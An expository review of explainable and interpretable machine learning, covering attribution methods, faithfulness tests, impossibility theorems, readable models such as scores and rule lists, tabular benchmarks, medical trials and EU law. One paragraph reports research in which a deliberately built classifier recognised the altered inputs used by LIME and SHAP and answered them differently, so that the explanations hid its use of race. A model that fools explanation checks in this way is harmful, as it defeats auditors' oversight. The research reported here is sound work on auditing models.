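Suppose a network predicts wheat yield from rain and fertiliser. It predicts 2 tonnes per hectare for a dry, unfertilised field (the baseline), 4 with good rain alone, 3 with fertiliser alone and 7 with both. For a field with both, rain raises the prediction by 4 − 2 = 2 tonnes if it is added first and by 7 − 3 = 4 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. Fertiliser adds 1 or 3 tonnes, so its value is 2. The two values sum to 5 tonnes, the difference between this prediction and the baseline.

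Without the rain, the prediction would fall by 4 tonnes, because the fertiliser would then do less good. Shapley's rule splits this joint effect of rain and fertiliser evenly between the two features, so the value of 3 for rain does not correspond to any single change in the weather. Applying the rule also takes much more computation as features are added, since 30 features form more than a billion sets, so software estimates the values from a sample of sets. For images, the software can treat patches of similar neighbouring pixels as single features, as in the tests in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

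### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

In the simplest kind of saliency map, the brightness of pixel i is |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which measures how fast the output f changes when that pixel changes slightly. These maps are often noisy, so SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added; *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* used 64 copies. Occlusion blanks out one square of the image at a time and records the effect on the output. LIME alters the input in many ways and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

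The gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. If the wheat network predicts no further gain from rain above 600 mm, then a field with 700 mm has a gradient of zero for rain, although the prediction would collapse in a drought. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

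For the wet field, this line passes through the dry conditions in which rain made a difference. The gradient describes small changes near the actual input, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP compare that input with a baseline that may be far from it.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output. For the fertilised field with good rain, the smallest change that would bring the predicted yield down to 3 tonnes is the loss of the rain. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that people usually want this kind of contrast when they ask why something happened. They compare simplified local models such as LIME's to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very small or very large scales. Likewise, a local model can be useful to people who know where it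 stops being accurate, but it can mislead those who don't.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Other researchers try to trace the computation inside the network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe mechanistic interpretability as a set of techniques for explaining a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Single units are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the list h of all the units' outputs as

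h ≈ Dz,

where each column of D is a pattern of activity, called a feature, and z lists how strongly each feature is present. Here a feature is something inside the network, not one of its inputs. Training keeps most entries of z at zero, so that a few features account for each input. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, z comes from a single network layer, z = σ(Wh + b), which makes the method fast enough for large models. In models of protein sequences, some of these features correspond to binding sites, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026).

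A network may contain information that has no effect on its output, so researchers test whether it uses a feature by suppressing or changing that feature and observing the output. Even when the output changes, Hu and colleagues warn, the effect does not reveal what the feature does. In their example, briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the bird recovers its song. The brief silencing had disturbed other regions downstream. Networks can also compensate for a missing part, by amounts that vary with the input.

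In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the functions of about 90 per cent of neurons can be explained, according to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026). If that also holds for scientific models, researchers will be able to explain far more of their neurons than many expected. To explain a whole model, they would still have to find out how its neurons work together.

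### Tests of faithfulness

One way to test an explanation method is to scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers. Some methods still produced almost the same saliency maps, which evidently showed the edges in the image more than anything the classifier had learned.

People can also manipulate explanations on purpose. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that judged real defendants by race alone. LIME and SHAP explain a model by feeding it altered records, so the researchers designed theirs to recognise such records and judge them by an irrelevant feature. The explanations then often named the irrelevant feature and hid the role of race. *φ-Table* (2025) cites work by Dombrowski and colleagues, who changed images imperceptibly so that the explanation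 changed drastically while the prediction stayed nearly the same.

More recent tests on scientific and medical data have given mixed results. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tested 12 attribution methods on networks that classify electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They had 873,710 recordings and trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, changing only the random starting weights. All the networks were accurate, but when the researchers applied the same method to two networks trained for the same diagnosis, the correlation between the resulting maps averaged only 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods. Maps from different families of methods agreed even less. When they randomised the weights of one network, most methods produced maps that no longer resembled the originals at all, but maps from plain saliency, SmoothGrad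 and guided backpropagation still resembled them somewhat.

Only the last of these results is direct evidence of unfaithfulness. Two methods may disagree because they measure different things, as the gradient and the Shapley value do for the wet field. Two networks with the same accuracy may also compute their answers differently, and then faithful maps should differ. Neither possibility helps a cardiologist who wants to learn from the maps which part of the heartbeat matters.

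Faithfulness also varies with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored explanations of sets of about equally accurate models, using a rank correlation on which random attributions score about zero. SHAP scored 0.63 on California house prices and 0.29 on wine quality, while LIME scored 0.71 and 0.31. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features found by a sparse autoencoder and compared its values with the effect of changing each feature. The values had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and did not reliably indicate its direction.

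Mechanistic methods have similar problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. The 2025 paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against alternative accounts of the computation.

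### Impossibility theorems

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are popular partly for their mathematical properties. They are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with these two properties can do no better than guessing at questions users commonly ask.

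Suppose two models predict wheat yield from temperature alone. Both predict 7 tonnes at 18 °C, and both average 5 tonnes over the baseline. Completeness then requires the attribution to be 7 − 5 = 2 for both. Yet at 19 °C one model may predict more than 7 tonnes and the other less, provided their predictions at other temperatures keep the averages equal. Someone who knows only the attribution therefore cannot tell which model it came from. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features, because a model may respond to only one of them.

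In the general theorem, a user has to decide between two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the probability of a correct decision when the model has the first behaviour, in the worst case over all such models, and let sensitivity be the same for the second. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

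The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within a neighbourhood of the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and the methods give the right answer for linear models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to whole groups instead of individual features.

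The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP might still work on the networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. They used SHAP and other explanation methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance for single pixels in images.

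Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on measured survival. The theorem shows that this does not follow. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by varying the feature over the range of interest and recording the outputs. This takes more computing, and the user must first define the question exactly, but the test then answers that question. Some newer methods also prove that an explanation holds for every input in a region.

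### From the model to the mechanism

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even if researchers could always get a faithful explanation of a model, they still could not conclude from it how the world works. Let f be the real process, h the model trained to approximate it, and g an explanation of h. Scientists check reliability by comparing the predictions of h with the outcomes of f, and faithfulness by comparing g with h. Neither check tests whether h reaches its outputs in the way that f produces its outcomes, which a claim about mechanism requires. Oh and Jin conclude that making h more reliable or g more faithful cannot establish this match.

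Suppose two genes, A and B, are either both active or both inactive in every tumour sampled. Tumours in which they are active resist a certain drug. A causes the resistance, and B merely switches on along with A. One trained model predicts resistance from A alone, and another predicts it from B alone. Both models are correct on every sample.

Now apply SHAP to a resistant tumour, with half of all samples resistant. For the model that uses A, the average output is 0.5. It rises to 1 once A has its actual value, and B never changes it. The Shapley value of A is therefore

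½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5,

and that of B is 0. For the model that uses B, the values are reversed. Both explanations are faithful, but only one of them names the cause of the resistance. A variant of SHAP fills in missing features only from samples that match the known ones, and it gives each gene 0.25 in both models. This reflects the fact that the genes always agree, but it hides which gene the model uses.

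More samples would not help distinguish the two models as long as genes A and B are always active or inactive together. A biologist could find out which model is right by silencing A in resistant cells while leaving B active. The cells would then respond to the drug, as only the model that uses A predicts.

Oh and Jin's own example comes from chest X-rays. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 with high accuracy. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs but also the markers that radiographers place to show left and right. When the researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, which confirmed what the saliency maps showed about the markers. The images of infected and healthy patients had come from different sources, which used different markers. The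 networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Testing elsewhere exposed this fault but might miss others like it. For instance, patient positioning was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets, so a network could rely on it and still pass.

The argument also applies to a model that matches the phenomenon on every possible input and uses no spurious feature. Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so one such model might work as the phenomenon does and another might not. Both would be perfectly reliable, and both could have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who inferred the phenomenon's mechanism from the first model would be right only by luck, because the same evidence would have supported a false conclusion drawn from the second.

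Scientists can build known causal relations into a model before training, so that it can only represent mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model may describe the real structure. But the scientist assumed that structure rather than learning it from the model.

One could object that the argument asks too much, since data never single out one theory with certainty and scientists manage without that certainty. A faithful explanation might at least make a mechanism more probable, if networks tended to pick up causes more often than things that merely accompany them. The X-ray networks suggest that researchers cannot assume this tendency, so they would have to establish separately whether it exists, for example by explaining models of systems whose mechanisms they already know.

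### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Sullivan's idea of link uncertainty leads to a similar conclusion with a more hopeful emphasis. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, she contrasts two opaque networks, one that recognises skin cancer from photographs and one that its makers said could infer sexual orientation from faces. Doctors have long known that a mole's appearance is related to disease. This independent evidence links the first network to its subject, so the network can help people understand skin cancer. The second network has no such support. Without independent evidence, a model offers at most a how-possibly explanation, which describes what might cause a phenomenon, rather than a how-actually explanation, which identifies what does cause it. Oh and Jin largely agree but add that even a how-possibly explanation needs some outside support, because otherwise nothing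 distinguishes a candidate cause from a quirk of the training data.

Mengaldo proposes using such candidates by comparing the "machine view", his term for the data that a model relied on, with what scientists already believe. Where the two differ, either the model has picked up something spurious or the scientists have something to learn. For this to work, the machine view must be accurate, reproducible and understandable to experts. Mengaldo also assumes that the model has learned causal relationships, which is what Oh and Jin say is missing. He admits that this assumption may be false and leaves experts to assess it. Reproducibility is also hard to achieve. Arends and colleagues found that maps for ECGs, one of Mengaldo's two examples, changed considerably when the networks were retrained.

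Experts can judge a surprising feature that a model relies on only if they already know something about the subject. In the University of Bonn's *AI in the natural sciences* (2025), the computational chemist Jürgen Bajorath gives the example of a network that recognises cars by their antennas. People can see that this is a poor criterion, but an alien who had never seen a car could not. Chemists looking for unknown causes are often in the alien's position. Bajorath recommends checking whether a feature could plausibly have the effect, then making and testing molecules that contain it. *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* likewise treats attributions as hypotheses about what makes a substance toxic.

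Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are more optimistic. They think explanations combined with causal analysis can reveal mechanisms, although they warn that some explanations give a false sense of understanding. They describe work in which researchers used SHAP to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow and then trained a controller to act on them, which was very effective. The controller's success is better evidence than an attribution alone, because acting on irrelevant structures would probably have achieved little. Vinuesa et al. also recommend methods that distil what a network has learned into short equations.

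In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reported a hypothesis derived from a neural network's internal representations. Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, represents DNA and the chemical marks on it. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find that nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length, accounted for most of the classifier's performance. Earlier studies had linked the disease to methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, but not to fragment length.

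To test the idea, the researchers built a simple classifier from 11 measures of fragment length, developing it on 81 people and testing it on 25 others from a separate study. The estimated probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person is 0.78. Similar classifiers based on methylation reached 0.55, barely better than chance. With so few people, the 95 per cent intervals run from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so it is uncertain which predicts better. The result in the second group makes it less likely that the pattern was peculiar to the first group, but both could share a confounder, as both X-ray datasets did. Goodfire says that only further experiments can show whether fragment length reflects the biology of the disease.

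Biologists have run an experiment like the silencing of gene A on a protein called AKR1C3. According to *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, researchers trained a model, ProteinTalks, on measurements of how the proteins in cells respond to disturbances, and used SHAP to identify AKR1C3 as a possible cause of drug resistance. They then reduced the cells' production of the protein with siRNA, short RNA molecules that block a chosen gene, and the result supported the proposed role. The causal evidence comes from this last step, and SHAP helped the researchers choose which of many proteins to test. One success is not enough to establish how often such suggestions are right, so researchers would also have to count the failures and compare SHAP's suggestions with targets chosen by simple correlation.

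### The proposal to move beyond explainable AI

Some critics think researchers should stop trying to explain black boxes after the fact. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (February 2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues argued that such explanations are paradoxical. If a simpler model were completely faithful to a black box, people could read that model instead, and the original would no longer be a black box. If the simpler model is not completely faithful, users cannot know when it is wrong. They mainly object to explanations meant to win users' trust, and they accept that the same tools can help developers find faults.

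The paradox depends on treating a faithful explanation as a complete one, but an explanation can be correct about one aspect of a model and leave out the rest. By swapping the markers on X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues showed that the networks relied on those markers, although the researchers could not have written down everything else the networks computed. This reliance alone was enough to cast doubt on the networks' accuracy at other hospitals.

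Afroogh and colleagues want to replace post-hoc explanation with four lines of work. Experts would test and certify AI systems by agreed procedures, and philosophers and scientists would work out when an AI's output counts as knowledge. Designers would adapt systems to particular groups of users. Interpretability researchers would continue to study models, but without making claims about the phenomena the models predict. This division fits Oh and Jin's argument well. But certification suits predictions better than mechanisms, because experts who only compared predictions with existing samples would certify both gene models. They would need an experiment that separates A from B to find out which gene causes the resistance, and they would know which experiment to run if they had a faithful explanation of each model.

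## Do high-stakes decisions need models that people can read?

A readable model needs no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should therefore use readable models for decisions that can seriously harm people, and stop attaching explanations to black boxes. She reasoned that a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the black box, while an imperfect one may be wrong in the case that a judge or doctor is deciding. Afroogh and colleagues later called this a paradox.

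Some of her reasons are more practical. COMPAS, the program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff have a 1 per cent chance of mistyping each input, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. With three inputs it would be about 3 per cent. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know they have to allow for that themselves. With a readable model, they could see that the charge was missing.

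Secrecy also makes accusations hard to settle. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS's scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so an imitation can use race even if COMPAS never does. If the company had published the original model, anyone could have settled this dispute by reading it.

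The case for readable models would be weaker if they made many more mistakes, because a wrong diagnosis harms the patient even when the reasoning behind it is clear. Rudin argues that they do not for most data of this kind, and says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box.

### Scores, rule lists and additive models

Doctors and courts used readable models long before machine learning. Many of these are scoring systems, which add up a few whole numbers. Physicians have written hundreds of them by hand, but an algorithm can also choose the features and points from data. An algorithm called RiskSLIM produced a score for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A person gets one point for being 18 to 24 at release, loses one for being 40 or older, and gets further points for various prior arrests. The published risks follow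 the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)).

A 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, so the predicted risk is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent. A 30-year-old with no prior arrests scores 0, which gives 26.9 per cent, and a 45-year-old scores −1, which gives 11.9 per cent. The defendant's lawyer can check this sum in court, and can also object that the predicted risk drops from 50 to 27 per cent on a person's 25th birthday, although nobody's actual risk changes that suddenly.

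Rule lists are even shorter. An algorithm called CORELS produced one for arrests within two years, using data from Broward County in Florida. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. To find the list, CORELS minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

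With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of the cases. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute and proved that no other list of this type scores better. This formal guarantee applies to the training data and does not extend to defendants in another state.

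Additive models can represent more gradual effects. They have the form

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_k(x_k),

where each f_i is a curve that people can plot and inspect. As Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, a linear model has to change the risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age, whereas a curve can fall steeply at first and then level off. A widely used type, the Explainable Boosting Machine or EBM, also includes surfaces for pairs of features, such as age together with prior arrests.

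Publishing the curves and surfaces doesn't guarantee that people can interpret them. According to *BAM* (Koike, 2026), the surfaces that EBMs and similar methods learn are often too irregular for practitioners to compare with what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative limits each surface to a single smooth, asymmetric peak. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted surfaces.

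Even simple curves can mislead someone who looks at them one at a time. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from home-equity loan data. A user who sees one curve with a large positive value might conclude that this feature alone secures a favourable decision, when small changes in two other features could reverse it. Plotting a sample of points may also miss the lowest part of a curve. Bassan and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that finds the smallest set of features that provably fixes the decision, whatever small changes occur in the others. For an ordinary network, the number of checks this requires can grow exponentially with the number of features. The additive form that makes a model readable can also make proof easier, because each curve can be analysed separately, and the number of checks after that grows only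 with the logarithm of the number of features.

### The Rashomon set

Why should such small models ever match large ones? The usual answer starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. In 2001 he noted that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) writes the set of good models as

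R = {f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε},

where F is the family of models under consideration, L is the error on the training data, f\* is the best model and ε is the extra error that one is willing to accept. If the best model misclassifies 3,000 of 10,000 cases and ε is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model that misclassifies at most 3,100.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which this set must contain a simple model. Each possible model can be pictured as a point in space, with similar models close together. The paper assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ, much as a wiggly curve often has a smoother one close to it. If balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each ball contains a simple model, which is accurate because the whole ball lies inside the set. The set therefore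 contains at least as many accurate simple models as there are balls. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that the larger the Rashomon set, the more simple models it contains.

Noise tends to enlarge the set of models that perform about equally well. Suppose 60 per cent of defendants with a certain record are arrested again. A model that predicts arrest for all of them is wrong 40 per cent of the time. A more complex model can do better only if the data contain something that distinguishes those who will be arrested from the rest, and often they don't. Rudin adds that models fitted to noisy data do worse on new cases, which pushes analysts towards simpler families of models, where a larger share look about equally good.

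The argument depends on the Rashomon set being large, which is hard to check before choosing a model because computing the whole set is generally infeasible. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb based on training several very different kinds of model. If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large. If one opaque method clearly outperforms the rest, there is less reason to expect a simple model to match it.

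When a Rashomon set is large, an accurate and readable model may still leave out the cause of what it predicts. The two models of drug resistance belong to the same Rashomon set and are both readable, but only one used the gene that causes resistance. Breiman used this point against statisticians who took a well-fitting equation for a description of nature. Rudin accepts it and recommends studying causes with methods that do not depend on any single model.

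Two models that each misclassify 3,000 of 10,000 people could disagree about as many as 6,000 of them, if they never misclassify the same person. So a court's choice of model may also decide whether a particular defendant is released. Readability doesn't remove this arbitrariness, but it lets the defendant see which rule the court chose and argue for another.

### The accuracy cost on tables

Recidivism prediction made Rudin's argument famous. On the Florida data, the three rules from CORELS had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported a similar result for a linear model that used only age and the number of prior convictions. It was right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for COMPAS. COMPAS may have been a weak benchmark, because experts designed it from surveys rather than using a standard machine-learning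 algorithm. But Dressel and Farid also trained a more flexible opaque model on the same data, and it did no better than COMPAS.

Rudin reports the same pattern from a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. The data included typed trouble tickets and cable records from the nineteenth century. Complex methods did not improve on logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities. Because the power company's engineers could read that model, they noticed mistakes in the data and helped correct them. These corrections improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm had.

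*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader comparison. It examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research, kept 51 that represent realistic prediction problems on tables, and tuned 16 kinds of model on them, including EBMs and TabPFNv2, an opaque network pretrained for tables. The results below are for tuned models. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so higher is better. For the typical error, lower is better.

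| Prediction | Measure | Linear model | EBM | TabPFNv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Credit risk, 1,000 borrowers | AUC | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.773 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.842 |
| Health insurance costs | Typical error | 6,085 | 4,500 | 4,650 |
| Strength of concrete | Typical error | 8.16 | 4.43 | 4.17 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | Typical error | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.11 |

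For credit and diabetes, the readable EBM loses almost no accuracy, and for insurance costs it has the smallest error of the three models. On wing noise, though, its error is about 76 per cent larger than the opaque network's. The wing-noise data come from wind-tunnel experiments, where little is random and the noise depends on the combination of frequency, air speed, angle and wing size. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose accuracy when many variables interact in this way. The contrast also fits the Rashomon argument, because whether a person repays a loan is much more random than a measurement in a wind tunnel.

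Across all 51 datasets, the tuned EBM was moderately less accurate than the best method for each dataset, whose error was on average 15 per cent lower. The same gap was 8 per cent for CatBoost, an opaque method that adds up many small decision trees, and 31 per cent for linear models. Much of the loss of accuracy that people attribute to readability therefore comes from requiring models to be linear.

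An analyst who wants a readable model will usually have to try several kinds. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short equations were best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, and a dataset's properties were little help in choosing one. The methods that aim for the smallest models took considerably longer to train.

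Models pretrained on tables have raised the standard that readable models must meet. Developers train such a network on many artificial tables. The user then gives it a table of past cases and a new case, and it returns a prediction without fitting a separate model to the data, so the user has even less to inspect than usual. In 2025, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* reported that TabPFN beat tuned tree-based models on most datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) extends the method to a million rows and reports that the new version beats tuned tree-based models in 80 per cent of comparisons. However, the margin in such comparisons can be tiny, as the credit data show.

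In medicine the advantage of these networks is less consistent. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found no consistent gain in accuracy from TabPFN over older opaque methods. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* found a large gain over logistic regression, a readable model. With the same ten predictors, TabPFN reached an AUC of 0.822 and logistic regression reached 0.728. But the sample was small, and the results varied between test groups by nearly as much as the difference between the two models.

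Doctors also need calibrated risks, meaning that of the patients given a 20 per cent risk, about 20 per cent should have the event. Nobody knows real patients' true risks, so Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose risks were known. By one standard measure of calibration, the pretrained networks and a form of logistic regression performed equally well in about three quarters of the 48 main scenarios. The networks did better only when there were 200 patients and the event was rare. In another 1,000 randomly chosen settings, the networks' calibration error was clearly smaller in 25 to 38 per cent and clearly larger in none. A hospital with few patients might reasonably prefer the network, but one with thousands has little to gain from it.

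Some researchers think people can keep a black box's accuracy and still get most of the insight a readable model offers. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The paper proposes keeping the black box and plotting how its average prediction changes with each feature. If the features are independent, these plots form the best additive summary of the black box. This approach suits research, where people often want only a summary. In a courtroom, Rudin's objection still applies, because the summary would not be the model that scored the defendant. The independence condition would also fail there, because age and criminal record are related.

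Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions, and the weaker one looks easier to defend because the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much. The stronger rule would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem. A court or hospital could then judge whether the difference in accuracy justifies using the black box.

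### Images

No one has written a rule list that recognises a tumour from millions of pixels. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a score or an additive model has no natural features to use. The Rashomon argument is also weaker for images. Rudin observes that the right answer in image recognition is usually not random, because a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Better models can therefore keep reducing the error, and very large networks now dominate work on images and language.

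Researchers can still build some structure into such networks. *Interpretable Machine Learning* claims that networks designed to classify an image by comparing parts of it with known cases have performed as well as unconstrained ones. A doctor using one could see which earlier tumour it had matched to a spot on a scan, but not why the two count as similar, because the network computes the resemblance in layers that nobody can follow. Such a network is easier to question than an ordinary one, although it isn't readable the way a point score is.

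### Testing treatments and testing models

Medicine has long accepted treatments that nobody could explain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should treat AI the same way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of its mechanism. They rely on evidence that the drugs help. Trusting a convincing mechanism can even be dangerous. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. A trial reported in 1989 found that two of these drugs raised the death rate.

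Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a similar argument about explanations of medical AI in 2021. A heat map can show which part of an X-ray influenced a network but not what the network found there, so a doctor cannot use it to tell whether the diagnosis is right. They recommended thoroughly validating the AI in different groups of patients instead. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence in a system, from reliance, which rests on verified results.

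Neither argument is a case against readable models. London gives no reason to choose a black box when an EBM is just as accurate, and validation can miss a fault that a readable model exposes. In the 1990s researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One model, a set of rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals had given asthmatics with pneumonia intensive care, which saved many of them. A test on further records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule. But if doctors had acted on it, they would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered the asthmatics' risk.

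A randomised trial of the model in use could have revealed the danger by showing what happened to patients when doctors followed its predictions. Few AI systems have had such a trial, and the largest success so far is in breast cancer screening. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The system also marked suspicious areas, but it did not explain how it arrived at the score.

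Radiologists found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The women benefited from a system that nobody could read, and the evidence for this came from comparing outcomes in the two groups.

The percentages make the gain look easier to interpret than it is. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Suppose that without AI, radiologists find 74 cancers at screening and 26 more appear later. The published percentages then imply that with AI, about 95 would be found at screening and 23 would appear later. That is about 21 more found at screening but only 3 fewer afterwards. The next screening would probably have found some of the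 extra cancers, at a later stage. Others might never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can distinguish these possibilities. An explanation of the network's scores would not help much, because doctors often cannot tell which early tumours will grow.

A trial of this kind is also expensive, and it tests one system in one setting. If the manufacturer retrains the network or a hospital buys different scanners, the result may no longer hold, just as the X-ray networks that relied on side markers did worse at new hospitals. London's standard therefore requires hospitals to keep checking results as long as they use the system.

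### Legal duties

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2018 Rudin complained that it was unclear whether this information had to be accurate. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of the agency's automated assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, so an invented or merely plausible account is not enough.

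A company also cannot meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can produce for a black box by testing altered applications. Shapley values would not reliably show how the result would change. Rudin doubts that counterfactuals are enough for serious decisions, partly because the smallest useful change differs from person to person. One applicant can easily pay off 1,000 euros of debt, while another would find it easier to change jobs. If a company invokes trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in the information.

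The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in credit, employment and justice. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The Act does not, however, require a model that people can read.

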